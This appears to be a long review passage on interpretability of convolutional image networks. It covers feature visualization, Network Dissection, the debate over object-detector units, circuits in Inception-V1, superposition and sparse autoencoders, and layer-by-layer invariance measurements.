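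Nie and colleagues found that deconvolution reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail in an untrained VGG-16 network with random weights. In a trained VGG-16, it reproduced only some parts of the image, but the result hardly changed when they started from a different class score. The result for a photograph of a panda also hardly changed when they altered the photograph very slightly to make the network classify it as a busby, a type of fur hat.

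These experiments started from class scores, not from single intermediate units. They show that the detail in a deconvolution picture is poor evidence of what a unit has learned, but they don't explain why the nine patches that activate one map most strongly all contain dogs' faces. The main evidence that features progress from corners to objects is therefore which patches activate each map.

### Synthesizing an image for a unit

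Activation maximization doesn't need a photograph at all. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's response u(x), keeping the network's weights fixed:

x ← x + η · ∂u(x)/∂x,

where η is a small step size. For a first-layer unit before the ReLU, the gradient is the filter itself, so the image gradually turns into a copy of the filter. For later units the gradient changes as the image changes, and the procedure finds only a local maximum.

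Without further constraints, the result is often a fine-grained pattern that people can't interpret (*Probing the Probes*, 2025). A common remedy is to randomly rotate, rescale and crop the image between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. This makes the pictures clearer but less useful as evidence of invariance, because the procedure favours patterns that tolerate small transformations. Another remedy is to search only among images that a separately trained generator can produce.

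Chris Olah and colleagues used pictures made by activation maximization to describe the layers of Inception-V1, an image classifier, under headings such as textures and object parts. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked how reliable such pictures are. They first built networks that produced misleading ones. In one network, they added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.5 per cent accuracy. A unit then passed on a feather detector's signal for photographs and a doughnut detector's signal for synthetic images. Because activation maximization produces synthetic images, it drew doughnuts for a unit that responded only to feathers in photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one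 layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a circuit, so they also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They synthesized images for its output units, which have known classes, and compared each layer's responses to these images with its responses to photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its class was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A synthetic image of a cat can evidently produce a high cat score without exciting most of the earlier units that photographs of cats excite.

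This test covered only pictures of output units, and pictures of hidden units might do better. But Geirhos and colleagues also proved, more generally, that knowing exactly where a function has its maximum and minimum isn't enough to reliably predict its other values, even if the function is known to be convex. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

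Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that existing visualization methods often produce repetitive or unrecognisable images, so they synthesized images whose internal features are distributed like those of real photographs. These images are easier to recognise, but the network may still process them differently from photographs.

Images that maximize a unit's response also don't show what suppresses it. Suppose a setter's coat raises a unit's response and a spaniel's snout lowers it. The images that excite the unit most will contain no spaniels, so neither a synthetic image nor a set of top photographs can reveal the suppression. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on ImageNet commonly use the absence of a feature as evidence in this way, especially to distinguish similar classes such as dog breeds. It recommends also searching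 for the image that minimizes the response, measured before the ReLU turns negative values into zero.

### Asking people what units respond to

With pictures alone, viewers must judge for themselves whether a layer is more abstract than the one before. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) turned this judgement into a count. It compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet and the other 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

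They first measured how much of the image each unit actually used. For the photographs that excited a unit most, they covered an 11×11 patch at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how much the response changed. These are the results for the scene network, in pixels:

| Layer | Theoretical receptive field | Measured receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 |
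| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 |

Measured receptive fields grow about fourfold from the first row to the last, while theoretical ones grow about tenfold. Units in deeper layers therefore cover more of the image, but much less than the architecture allows, which is consistent with the work on effective receptive fields. The widths were almost the same in the object network.

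Zhou and colleagues then showed online workers the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, cropped to the region the unit responded to. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit and assigned the theme to one of six types: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. In every layer, about 60 per cent of units had a theme that fitted more than 75 per cent of their images. Among these units, simple elements and colours were more common in early layers, and objects and scenes in late ones. In the object network, part detectors were most common around the fourth convolutional layer. The scene network had more object detectors than the object network, although it was trained without object labels.

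### Scoring units against labelled images

Workers can't label every unit of every large network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the task with a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one concept:

1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the images.
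2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold. Call this region M_k(x) for unit k and image x.
3. Compare it with L_c(x), the region where people marked concept c, using the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The sums are over the images, and the bars denote the number of pixels. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

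This cut-off is low, since two equally large regions pass with an overlap of only 8 per cent. But the fixed threshold also lowers the scores of good detectors, because it limits a unit to marking 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If a concept covers 5 per cent, even a unit that never marks a wrong pixel scores only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

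In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, published counts for the scene-trained AlexNet based on descriptions that people wrote without a fixed vocabulary. The table includes only units whose description other people accepted:

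| Type | Conv 1 | Conv 2 | Conv 3 | Conv 4 | Conv 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Accepted, of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Parts, objects and scenes make up 4 per cent of the accepted units in the first layer, 21 per cent in the second, 55 per cent in the third and 78 per cent in the fifth. The largest jump comes between the second and third layers, earlier than the usual account suggests, and the fifth layer still has 35 units for colours and textures. The layers mix types in proportions that change with depth. The same study also found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

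To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highlighted patches for each of these units and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The raters didn't know whether a person or the program had chosen the phrase.

| Share of labels accepted | Conv 1 | Conv 2 | Conv 3 | Conv 4 | Conv 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
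| Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels are worst for the simplest features. The collection has 584 object classes but only 47 textures and 11 colours. It has no category for plain edges or shapes, so even a perfectly consistent detector of diagonal edges would have no correct label. Part of the rise in the number of detectors with depth could therefore come from the limited set of labels. The counts based on people's own descriptions don't have this problem, although people may also find it easier to name a wheel than a texture.

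The label given to a unit can change how abstract it appears. Network Dissection labelled one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer "crosswalk", while people described it as responding to horizontal lines. The method labelled another unit "chequered", which people labelled "windows".

A newer method, CLIP-Dissect, does not need images with marked regions. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains that the method uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score each image against a list of words. It then labels each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's responses. Researchers can add any number of words for simple patterns to the list, but the labels depend on how well CLIP matches those words to images.

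### Single units and mixtures of units

Network Dissection assumes that single units are the right things to label. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer by replacing them with 256 random mixtures of those units. This rotates the layer's space of responses (not the image). For example, if one unit responded to dogs and another to cars, a 45-degree rotation would give one unit that responds to both and another that responds to the difference between the two original responses.

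After a full random rotation of a layer's representation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could reverse it exactly. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

Training had thus aligned many concepts with single units, although accuracy did not require it. This supports labelling individual units, but it also means that a layer's detector count does not measure what the layer represents. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's responses, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Comparing detector counts between layers could be similarly misleading if one layer represents concepts in single units and another in mixtures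 of units. Some recent work therefore looks for features in mixtures from the start. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies activation maximization to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's responses as combinations of a few features at a time.

### The dispute over object detectors

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied an updated version of Network Dissection to a VGG-16 trained on scenes, using a segmentation program instead of human annotators to outline 1,825 concepts. The last convolutional layer had detectors for the most object classes, 51, compared with 28 two layers earlier. That earlier layer had detectors for the most part classes, 25, compared with 22 in the last layer. The earlier peak for parts fits the idea that networks assemble objects from parts, but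 a difference of three part classes is slight support.

One unit in the last layer responded to airplanes, though the training labels included only scenes, such as runways and hangars. A threshold on this unit separated ImageNet photographs of airplanes from other images with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, the average of its accuracy on the two groups.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, doubt that such units should be called object detectors. They examined thousands of units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so it counted as a butterfly detector under the 75 per cent rule of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch images in the collection, and another 72 produced no response at all.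 When Gale and colleagues lowered the activation threshold to the value that best separated monarchs from other images, over 99 per cent of the images above it showed something else.

Volunteers also looked at 100 images synthesized by activation maximization for each unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of units in the fifth convolutional layer, compared with 59.3 per cent in the output layer. Colours, shapes and textures didn't count as objects, so many of the rejected units may have had a clear theme of another type.

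The figures from the two sides are less contradictory than they look. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a set with one image from each class would contain two airplanes. If the airplane unit were right 85.6 per cent of the time on both airplanes and other images, it would respond on average to about 1.7 of the airplanes and 144 of the other images. Because 99 per cent of its responses would be false alarms, the unit would be almost useless as an airplane alarm, even though it recognises airplanes far better than chance. Gale and colleagues accept that the choice of term is partly a matter of definition, and that these units respond to features more common in some categories than in others.

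*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports similar results. It labelled 64 units in a late layer of a convolutional network and tested the labels on new images from Google. Half the units passed, each responding to at least 80 per cent of the images that matched its label. The unit labelled "snowy mountain" responded to 95 per cent of the images of snowy mountains, but also to 53 per cent of the other images.

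Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed why a check limited to the strongest images is so lenient. Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Proposed label | Share of exciting images that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

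Judging a unit only by the images that excite it most can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because this ignores the animals that don't excite the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting correct labels or adding wrong ones, and only five reliably detected these changes. The five included intersection over union but not the strongest-images measure, which was used for the worker labels of 2014 and the human ratings of Network Dissection. Looking only at the strongest images can also make a unit seem more abstract than it is. If a unit responds to orange and black stripes, its strongest images may all be butterflies, while its weaker responses to other striped things go unseen.

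A unit that is a poor detector by itself can still contribute evidence that the network needs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues measured how well their VGG-16 distinguished ski resorts from other scenes. Its accuracy was 81.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 64.0 per cent when they switched off the four most important units in the last convolutional layer, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With the 20 most important units off, it fell to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes dropped by less than one percentage point.

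### Following concepts from layer to layer

All these methods label each layer separately, so they can show parts in one layer and objects in the next without showing that the object features come from the part features. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this connection. They trained a three-layer network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and defined 21 concepts at three levels: strokes, local shapes such as corners, and whole digits. For each filter, they estimated how strongly it emphasised each concept in each image. If one filter's emphasis on corners rose and fell across images with a next-layer filter's emphasis on the digit 7, they counted this as a path from corners to 7.

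The researchers supplied the hierarchy of concepts themselves, and the networks were tiny by current standards (the larger had five layers). The correlation also can't establish that the first filter contributes to the second, since both could be responding to the same sevens. The weights between the two filters are more direct evidence, because they set the strength and sign of the first filter's effect on the second.

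## How the weights build a more invariant feature from simpler ones

Much of what researchers know about reading weights comes from Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers published in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the approach and defined a circuit as a group of features and the weights that connect them. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

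The same researchers sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, based on synthesized images, the photographs that excite each unit, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. The table lists the main features that first appear in each layer. Layers 4 and 5 have parallel branches with filters of different widths. Their receptive fields are those of the widest branch, calculated with the recursion given earlier.

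| Layer | Units | Receptive field (pixels) | Features that first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 7 | Edge filters, colour-contrast filters |
| 2 | 64 | 11 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and a swap of dark and light |
| 3 | 192 | 19 | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| 4 | 256 | 59 | Larger curves, small circles, eyes, triangles |
| 5 | 480 | 91 | Object boundaries, spirals, very small heads |

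The families are partly a matter of judgement. The researchers called some of them categories of convenience, and they studied a few units for months but many others for only minutes.

### Edges with either side dark

The first-layer edge filters are Gabor filters, the striped patches described earlier. Each responds only when an edge lines up with its stripes, and almost every one has a partner with the same weights multiplied by −1. The second layer's filters are one cell wide, so each unit takes a weighted sum of first-layer responses at a single position and applies a ReLU.

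Made-up numbers can show what such a sum achieves. Take two filters that cover four pixels in a row and have the same weights in every row:

A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, −1, 1).

Add their negatives, −A and −B, and let a second-layer unit sum the four responses after the ReLU, each with a weight of 1. For a single row of pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, the responses are:

| Pixels | A | −A | B | −B | Sum |
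|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 2 for a vertical edge at any of the three positions, whichever side is bright. It is 0 for a uniform patch or a horizontal edge, because every row in both is uniform. Without the negatives, the sum of A and B would vary between 0 and 2 across the six vertical edges, and the unit would miss two of them entirely.

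Because ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|, the unit computes |A| + |B|. This is close to the modulus that Mallat built into the scattering transform, but here training produced it. The unit also loses some information. The row 0 1 0 0 gives 2 as well, so its output doesn't distinguish an edge from a thin bright line.

The real second-layer units are less exact. They also add up filters at slightly different angles, which makes them somewhat tolerant of rotation, and a max pooling step between the two layers adds tolerance to shifts. This arrangement is very similar to the one Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells.

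### Units that respond to any of several cases

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects several versions of something separately, then combines them in a unit that responds to any of them. Whether a sum works this way depends on the bias. Suppose two lower units have responses f₁ and f₂ that are either 0 or 1. ReLU(f₁ + f₂) is positive when either is active, so this unit is more tolerant than its inputs. With a bias of −1, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is positive only when both are active, so the unit is more specific. Fukushima put the specific units (S-cells) and the tolerant units (C-cells) in separate layers, but a single layer of a convolutional network can contain both kinds.

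A more elaborate example is a circuit for dogs' heads that spans four layers of Inception-V1. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the network has many units for their features. For three layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Both pathways then feed into units that respond to a head facing either way.

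Suppose l and r measure the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two pathways compute ReLU(l − r) and ReLU(r − l), and the final unit adds them:

- Left-facing head, l = 3 and r = 1: 2 + 0 = 2.
- Right-facing head, l = 1 and r = 3: 0 + 2 = 2.
- A jumble of dog parts that fits both equally, l = 3 and r = 3: 0 + 0 = 0.

A unit that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would be just as tolerant of pose, but it would also respond when those parts were jumbled. *Zoom In* describes it as surprising that training found the more selective solution. The positions of the weights also fit this interpretation. For each of the two poses, the region where a head excites the final unit extends in a different direction from the centre, so the snout ends up in the same place.

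Some dog parts influence the final units directly, without passing through either of this circuit's pathways. The researchers had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

The template theory predicted this kind of wiring. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found many equivariant families of units, in which each unit detects a different version of the same pattern. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, while mirrored pairs are more common in the middle ones, perhaps because photographs show dogs facing both ways but seldom upside down.

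Later units often combine a family of earlier units that detect the same pattern in different orientations. For example, curve detectors at several angles feed a circle detector. This only weakly supports the template theory, because a circle looks the same at every angle, so a circle detector would be invariant to rotation however the network built it. The dog-head circuit is better evidence, since a left-facing head looks different from a right-facing one.

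A unit can also become invariant to one property while staying selective for another. For example, one horizontal-line detector has positive weights from horizontal colour contrasts of every hue and negative weights from vertical ones. Its response therefore depends on the line's direction but not on which colours meet there.

To see whether similar families would form in a network designed for them, the researchers trained one in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by construction. They did not tune it and its accuracy was very poor, but it still learned curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in the fifth layer of Inception-V1.

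### Building a curve detector

The fifth layer has a family of ten curve detectors that respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle of that size would be 120 pixels wide, more than the 91-pixel receptive field, so each unit responds to an arc. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of these units, its response gradually faded and the unit for the next orientation responded instead.

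Edge filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small curve detectors, and those feed the final curve detectors. At each step, a unit has positive weights for pieces that run along its preferred shape.

An arch detector could take input from three places. On the left, it would have a weight of +1 for a rising line and −1 for a falling one. At the top, it would have +1 for a level line, and on the right, +1 for a falling line and −1 for a rising one.

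| Shape | Left | Top | Right | Sum | After a bias of −1 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The weights in Inception-V1 look much like this. Olah and colleagues displayed the 5×5 grid of weights that connects a small curve detector to a larger one. When the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. (These grids multiply together the weights of two successive filters and leave out the ReLU between them.)

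Curve detectors still respond when dark and light are swapped, partly because their inputs do too. In tests with drawn curves, they also tolerated changes in colour and a wide range of radii but remained selective for orientation. However, tiny changes in a drawing could shift a detector's response by several standard deviations, which is the weakness of approximate invariance described earlier.

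These units also remain fairly selective for curves outside the images that excite them most. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each excited a particular curve detector. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the detector's total response over the whole image collection. Some of the rest came from faint curves the researcher had overlooked.

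Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building the detector from scratch. They set the weights of a small network by hand, following the scheme they had found in Inception-V1, and then showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The hand-built units responded approximately as the learned ones did.

The result shows that the scheme is sufficient to detect curves, but the learned units may also do other things, and they have many small weights that nobody has explained. The hand-built network, which had about 50,000 weights, captured the learned units' shape selectivity better than their invariance, because it did not reproduce their tolerance of colour and texture.

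### Exceptions to the ladder

The catalogue contains many exceptions to a steady progression from simple to complex features. The fifth layer has detectors of object boundaries, which combine several cues, such as a change of colour or a change from fine texture to a smooth surface, and respond mostly regardless of the direction of the change. But the same layer also has units that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another, a type that is already present in the third layer and continues into the seventh or eighth.

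Curve detectors are also spread over four successive layers, from the third to the sixth. One unit in the sixth layer seems to detect upward-facing curves but turns out to respond to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. People could describe what it detects as either a simple shape or part of an object.

Some properties that are easy for people to name take several layers to detect. Units that detect black and white, for example, first appear in the fourth layer because they depend on earlier colour detectors. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from units for particular colours, so they respond only when none of those colours is present.

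Many fifth-layer units have no simple description. Some respond to certain parts of animals but also to various other things. Automatic labels can hide this uncertainty. For example, Network Dissection's best match for one unit was "cat", but the unit seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

### Units that mix features

One unit in a later layer of Inception-V1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Synthesized images for this unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, which share no visible property. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

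This unit's weights resemble those of the dog-head unit, and both units respond to any of several cases. People call this unit mixed, rather than invariant like the dog-head unit, because its cases don't belong together. A test that only checks whether a unit responds to several different images can't distinguish a mixed unit from an invariant one.

Olah and colleagues traced how some units come to respond to both cars and dogs. A unit in a middle layer detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it on to another car unit. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

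It works as long as the mixed features seldom occur together. Suppose two units detect two breeds of dog, and a car excites both:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First breed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second breed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both breeds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover the car from the two dog units, and makes a mistake only when both breeds appear at the same position. But the weights become much harder to understand. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single connection between them has 25 possible interpretations.

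*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that, even without a shortage of units, a unit can mix features by chance or because the features are rotated relative to the units, as in the experiment by Bau and colleagues.

Weights can help separate mixed features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a method called PURE, which divides a mixed unit into several virtual units according to the earlier circuits that excite it. In principle, it could also divide a dog-head unit into left-facing and right-facing parts, so someone still has to decide which divisions are meaningful. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), describes another approach, which inserts extra layers with one feature per channel into a convolutional network. The modified network performs comparably to the original.

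### Curve features missing from the units

The ten curve detectors leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations in mixtures of units, using sparse autoencoders. These approximate the list of responses x at one position as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's space of responses, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i. Training reduces the error of the approximation and also penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the first five layers, with between two and eight times as many features as there were inputs.

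When Gorton tested the fifth-layer features with drawn curves, some matched the known curve detectors and others filled several of the gaps. The autoencoders also split units that had been hard to describe. A second-layer unit, unclassified in the original catalogue, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. A fifth-layer unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

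The least clear case was a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder produced two single-curve features and a third that responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew. This suggests that the unit mixes two features, but the result depends on the penalty's strength, which the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, which may not be typical.

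There may also be no definite number of "missing" detectors. Orientation varies continuously around a circle, and a larger autoencoder could divide that circle more finely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that each concept has its own independent direction. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* explains that no single autoencoder feature covers a whole curved structure, although a group of features can reconstruct it.

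If the curve features form such a structure, studying them as a group makes more sense than counting them. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, did this by training a related method on responses to rotated and mirrored copies of each image. The fifth-layer features fell into families similar to the ones researchers had already proposed, and lines and curves showed different patterns of invariance and equivariance. A line looks the same after half a turn, but an arc looks the same only after a full turn.

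### Tracing circuits in later layers

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this work to the middle layers of the same network. To trace a connection, Bozoukov removed one feature's activity and looked for the feature in the next layer that changed most. In one circuit, features for animals facing left and animals facing right both fed a feature for animals' faces. That feature fed features for white, fluffy dogs and for dogs' legs.

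The first step again combined simpler features into one that responded to any of several cases. But the combined feature responded mainly to animals near the bottom of the image, so it tolerated changes in direction but not in position. The next step made the features more specific again. This is only one example, but it shows that features can become more tolerant at one step and more specific at the next along a single path.

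Other methods trace circuits automatically. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, switch off a unit and measure how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. They keep a connection if the effect is large and the two units share enough of the images that activate them most. In a ResNet-50 shown a peacock, one circuit began with broad areas of blue, continued with blue scales and textured surfaces, and ended with blue patterns on decorative objects.

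The method favours steady progressions towards more complex features, like the one that appears here. Because it requires shared images, it tends to miss steps where a feature changes its subject, such as when edges become part of a curve. It also leaves out connections that lower a response, which are essential to both the dog-head and curve circuits.

Circuits that researchers find from example images can also change when the examples change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this in *Certified Circuits* by repeating the search on many random subsets of the images and keeping only the units that most searches find. If each search randomly leaves out 90 per cent of the images, and a unit appears in more than 90 per cent of searches, their theorem guarantees with high confidence that the unit would remain in the circuit after any four additions, removals or replacements of images.

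For the African crocodile class, the method kept units for features such as teeth and dropped a unit for birds. In tests on ResNets and a vision transformer, the stable circuits used up to 41 per cent fewer units and were up to 56 per cent more accurate on unusual images. The guarantee applies to which units the search selects, so a unit that responds to the water around crocodiles could still be kept if water appears in nearly all the photographs.

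## Measuring invariance layer by layer with transformed inputs

A unit's weights show how it could tolerate a change in the input. Researchers measure how much change it actually tolerates by transforming the input and comparing the unit's responses. They have devised many scores for this, and whether invariance appears to grow with depth sometimes depends on the score used.

### How often a unit keeps firing

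In 2009, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, treated each unit as a detector that is either on or off. A unit "fires" when its response exceeds a threshold, and they set each unit's threshold so that it fired for 1 per cent of random inputs. This share is the global firing rate, G. They then took the inputs that excited the unit most, transformed them slightly and counted how often it still fired, which gives the local firing rate, L. The score is

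S = L / G.

Most of the inputs were patches of video filmed at 60 frames a second, and each patch's transformed versions were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. The ten patches that excite a unit most, together with their neighbours, make 110 frames. If the unit fires for 33 of them, L is 0.3 and S = L/G = 0.3 / 0.01 = 30. A perfectly invariant unit would score 100. A unit that is always on has L = 1 and G = 1, so it scores 1.

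They first tested stacked autoencoders, in which each layer learns to reproduce the responses of the layer below. The average score rose as the networks grew from one layer to three. When they retrained the best network of each depth 100 times from different starting weights, the rise was far too consistent to be chance. But it was small compared with the effect of regularization (penalties during training that keep weights or responses small), which raised the score of a one-layer network from 25.9 to 32.4. The deeper networks were also somewhat less tolerant of shifts but more tolerant of rotation, both in the image plane and in depth.

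The second type was a convolutional deep belief network, which also learns without labels but has convolution and a form of max pooling. Here the second layer scored much higher than the first:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Striped patterns, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifting | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, turning in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

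Pooling produces part of this gain by design, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Receptive fields also grew from 11 to 31 pixels, so the same movement in a video crossed a smaller fraction of a second-layer unit's field. The video scores are also low in absolute terms. With G at 1 per cent, a score of 23 means that even the second-layer units did not fire in about three-quarters of the frames within a twelfth of a second of those that activated them most strongly.

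Goodfellow and colleagues also looked for units that signalled object categories in the Caltech-101 photographs, but none of their networks did well. Invariance had increased with depth in these networks, but their units showed little sign of abstraction.

### Comparing whole layers

Zeiler and Fergus measured invariance in whole layers instead of single units. They vertically shifted, rescaled or rotated five photographs by increasing amounts and measured the Euclidean distance between the original and transformed responses in layers 1 and 7. Small changes disturbed layer 1 far more than layer 7, where the effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shift or rescaling. The probability the network assigned to the correct class was stable under shifts and rescaling, but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

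Five photographs and two layers aren't enough to show where in the network the change happens. Equivariance also looks like a failure when measured by Euclidean distance. Suppose an edge gives one row of a feature map the responses 5, 0, 0, 0. After a shift by one place, the row is 0, 5, 0, 0, and its distance from the original is already at its maximum, √50 ≈ 7.1, although the response has only moved. After a shift by three places, the row is 0, 0, 0, 5, at the same distance.

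Lenc and Vedaldi avoided this problem by learning M_g, the map from original to transformed responses in the definition of equivariance. Their map for AlexNet first moves each response to the position where the transformation would carry it. A bank of linear filters then mixes the feature maps, so that edge detectors can exchange responses after a quarter turn. To train these filters, they gave the network transformed photographs, corrected one layer's responses with the map, and classified the result with the remaining layers.

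Turning photographs upside down raised AlexNet's error rate from 43 to 75 per cent. Applying a learned linear map after the first convolutional layer brought the error back down to 43 per cent, and applying one after the fifth brought it down to 51. For quarter turns, the error rates with these maps were 44 and 53 per cent. The first layer is therefore almost perfectly equivariant to these changes. The fifth is less so, but a linear map still recovers most of the lost accuracy.

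Maps learned from photographs without cats could help estimate how far a cat's head was tilted. On randomly rotated photographs, fifth-layer responses gave an average error of about 17 degrees, compared with 13 for a method that reran the network for every candidate angle.

The same maps made it possible to count invariant features. If M_g can predict a feature map's new responses from that feature map alone, it needs no mixing, and plain copying will do. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced as many filters with plain copying as they could before classification became more than 5 per cent worse. These are the percentages of feature maps that passed:

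| Layer | Mirror image | Rescaling by 0.71 | Upside down | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv 1 | 54 | 99 | 55 | 44 |
| Conv 2 | 51 | 27 | 18 | 11 |
| Conv 3 | 62 | 77 | 34 | 31 |
| Conv 4 | 89 | 98 | 32 | 26 |
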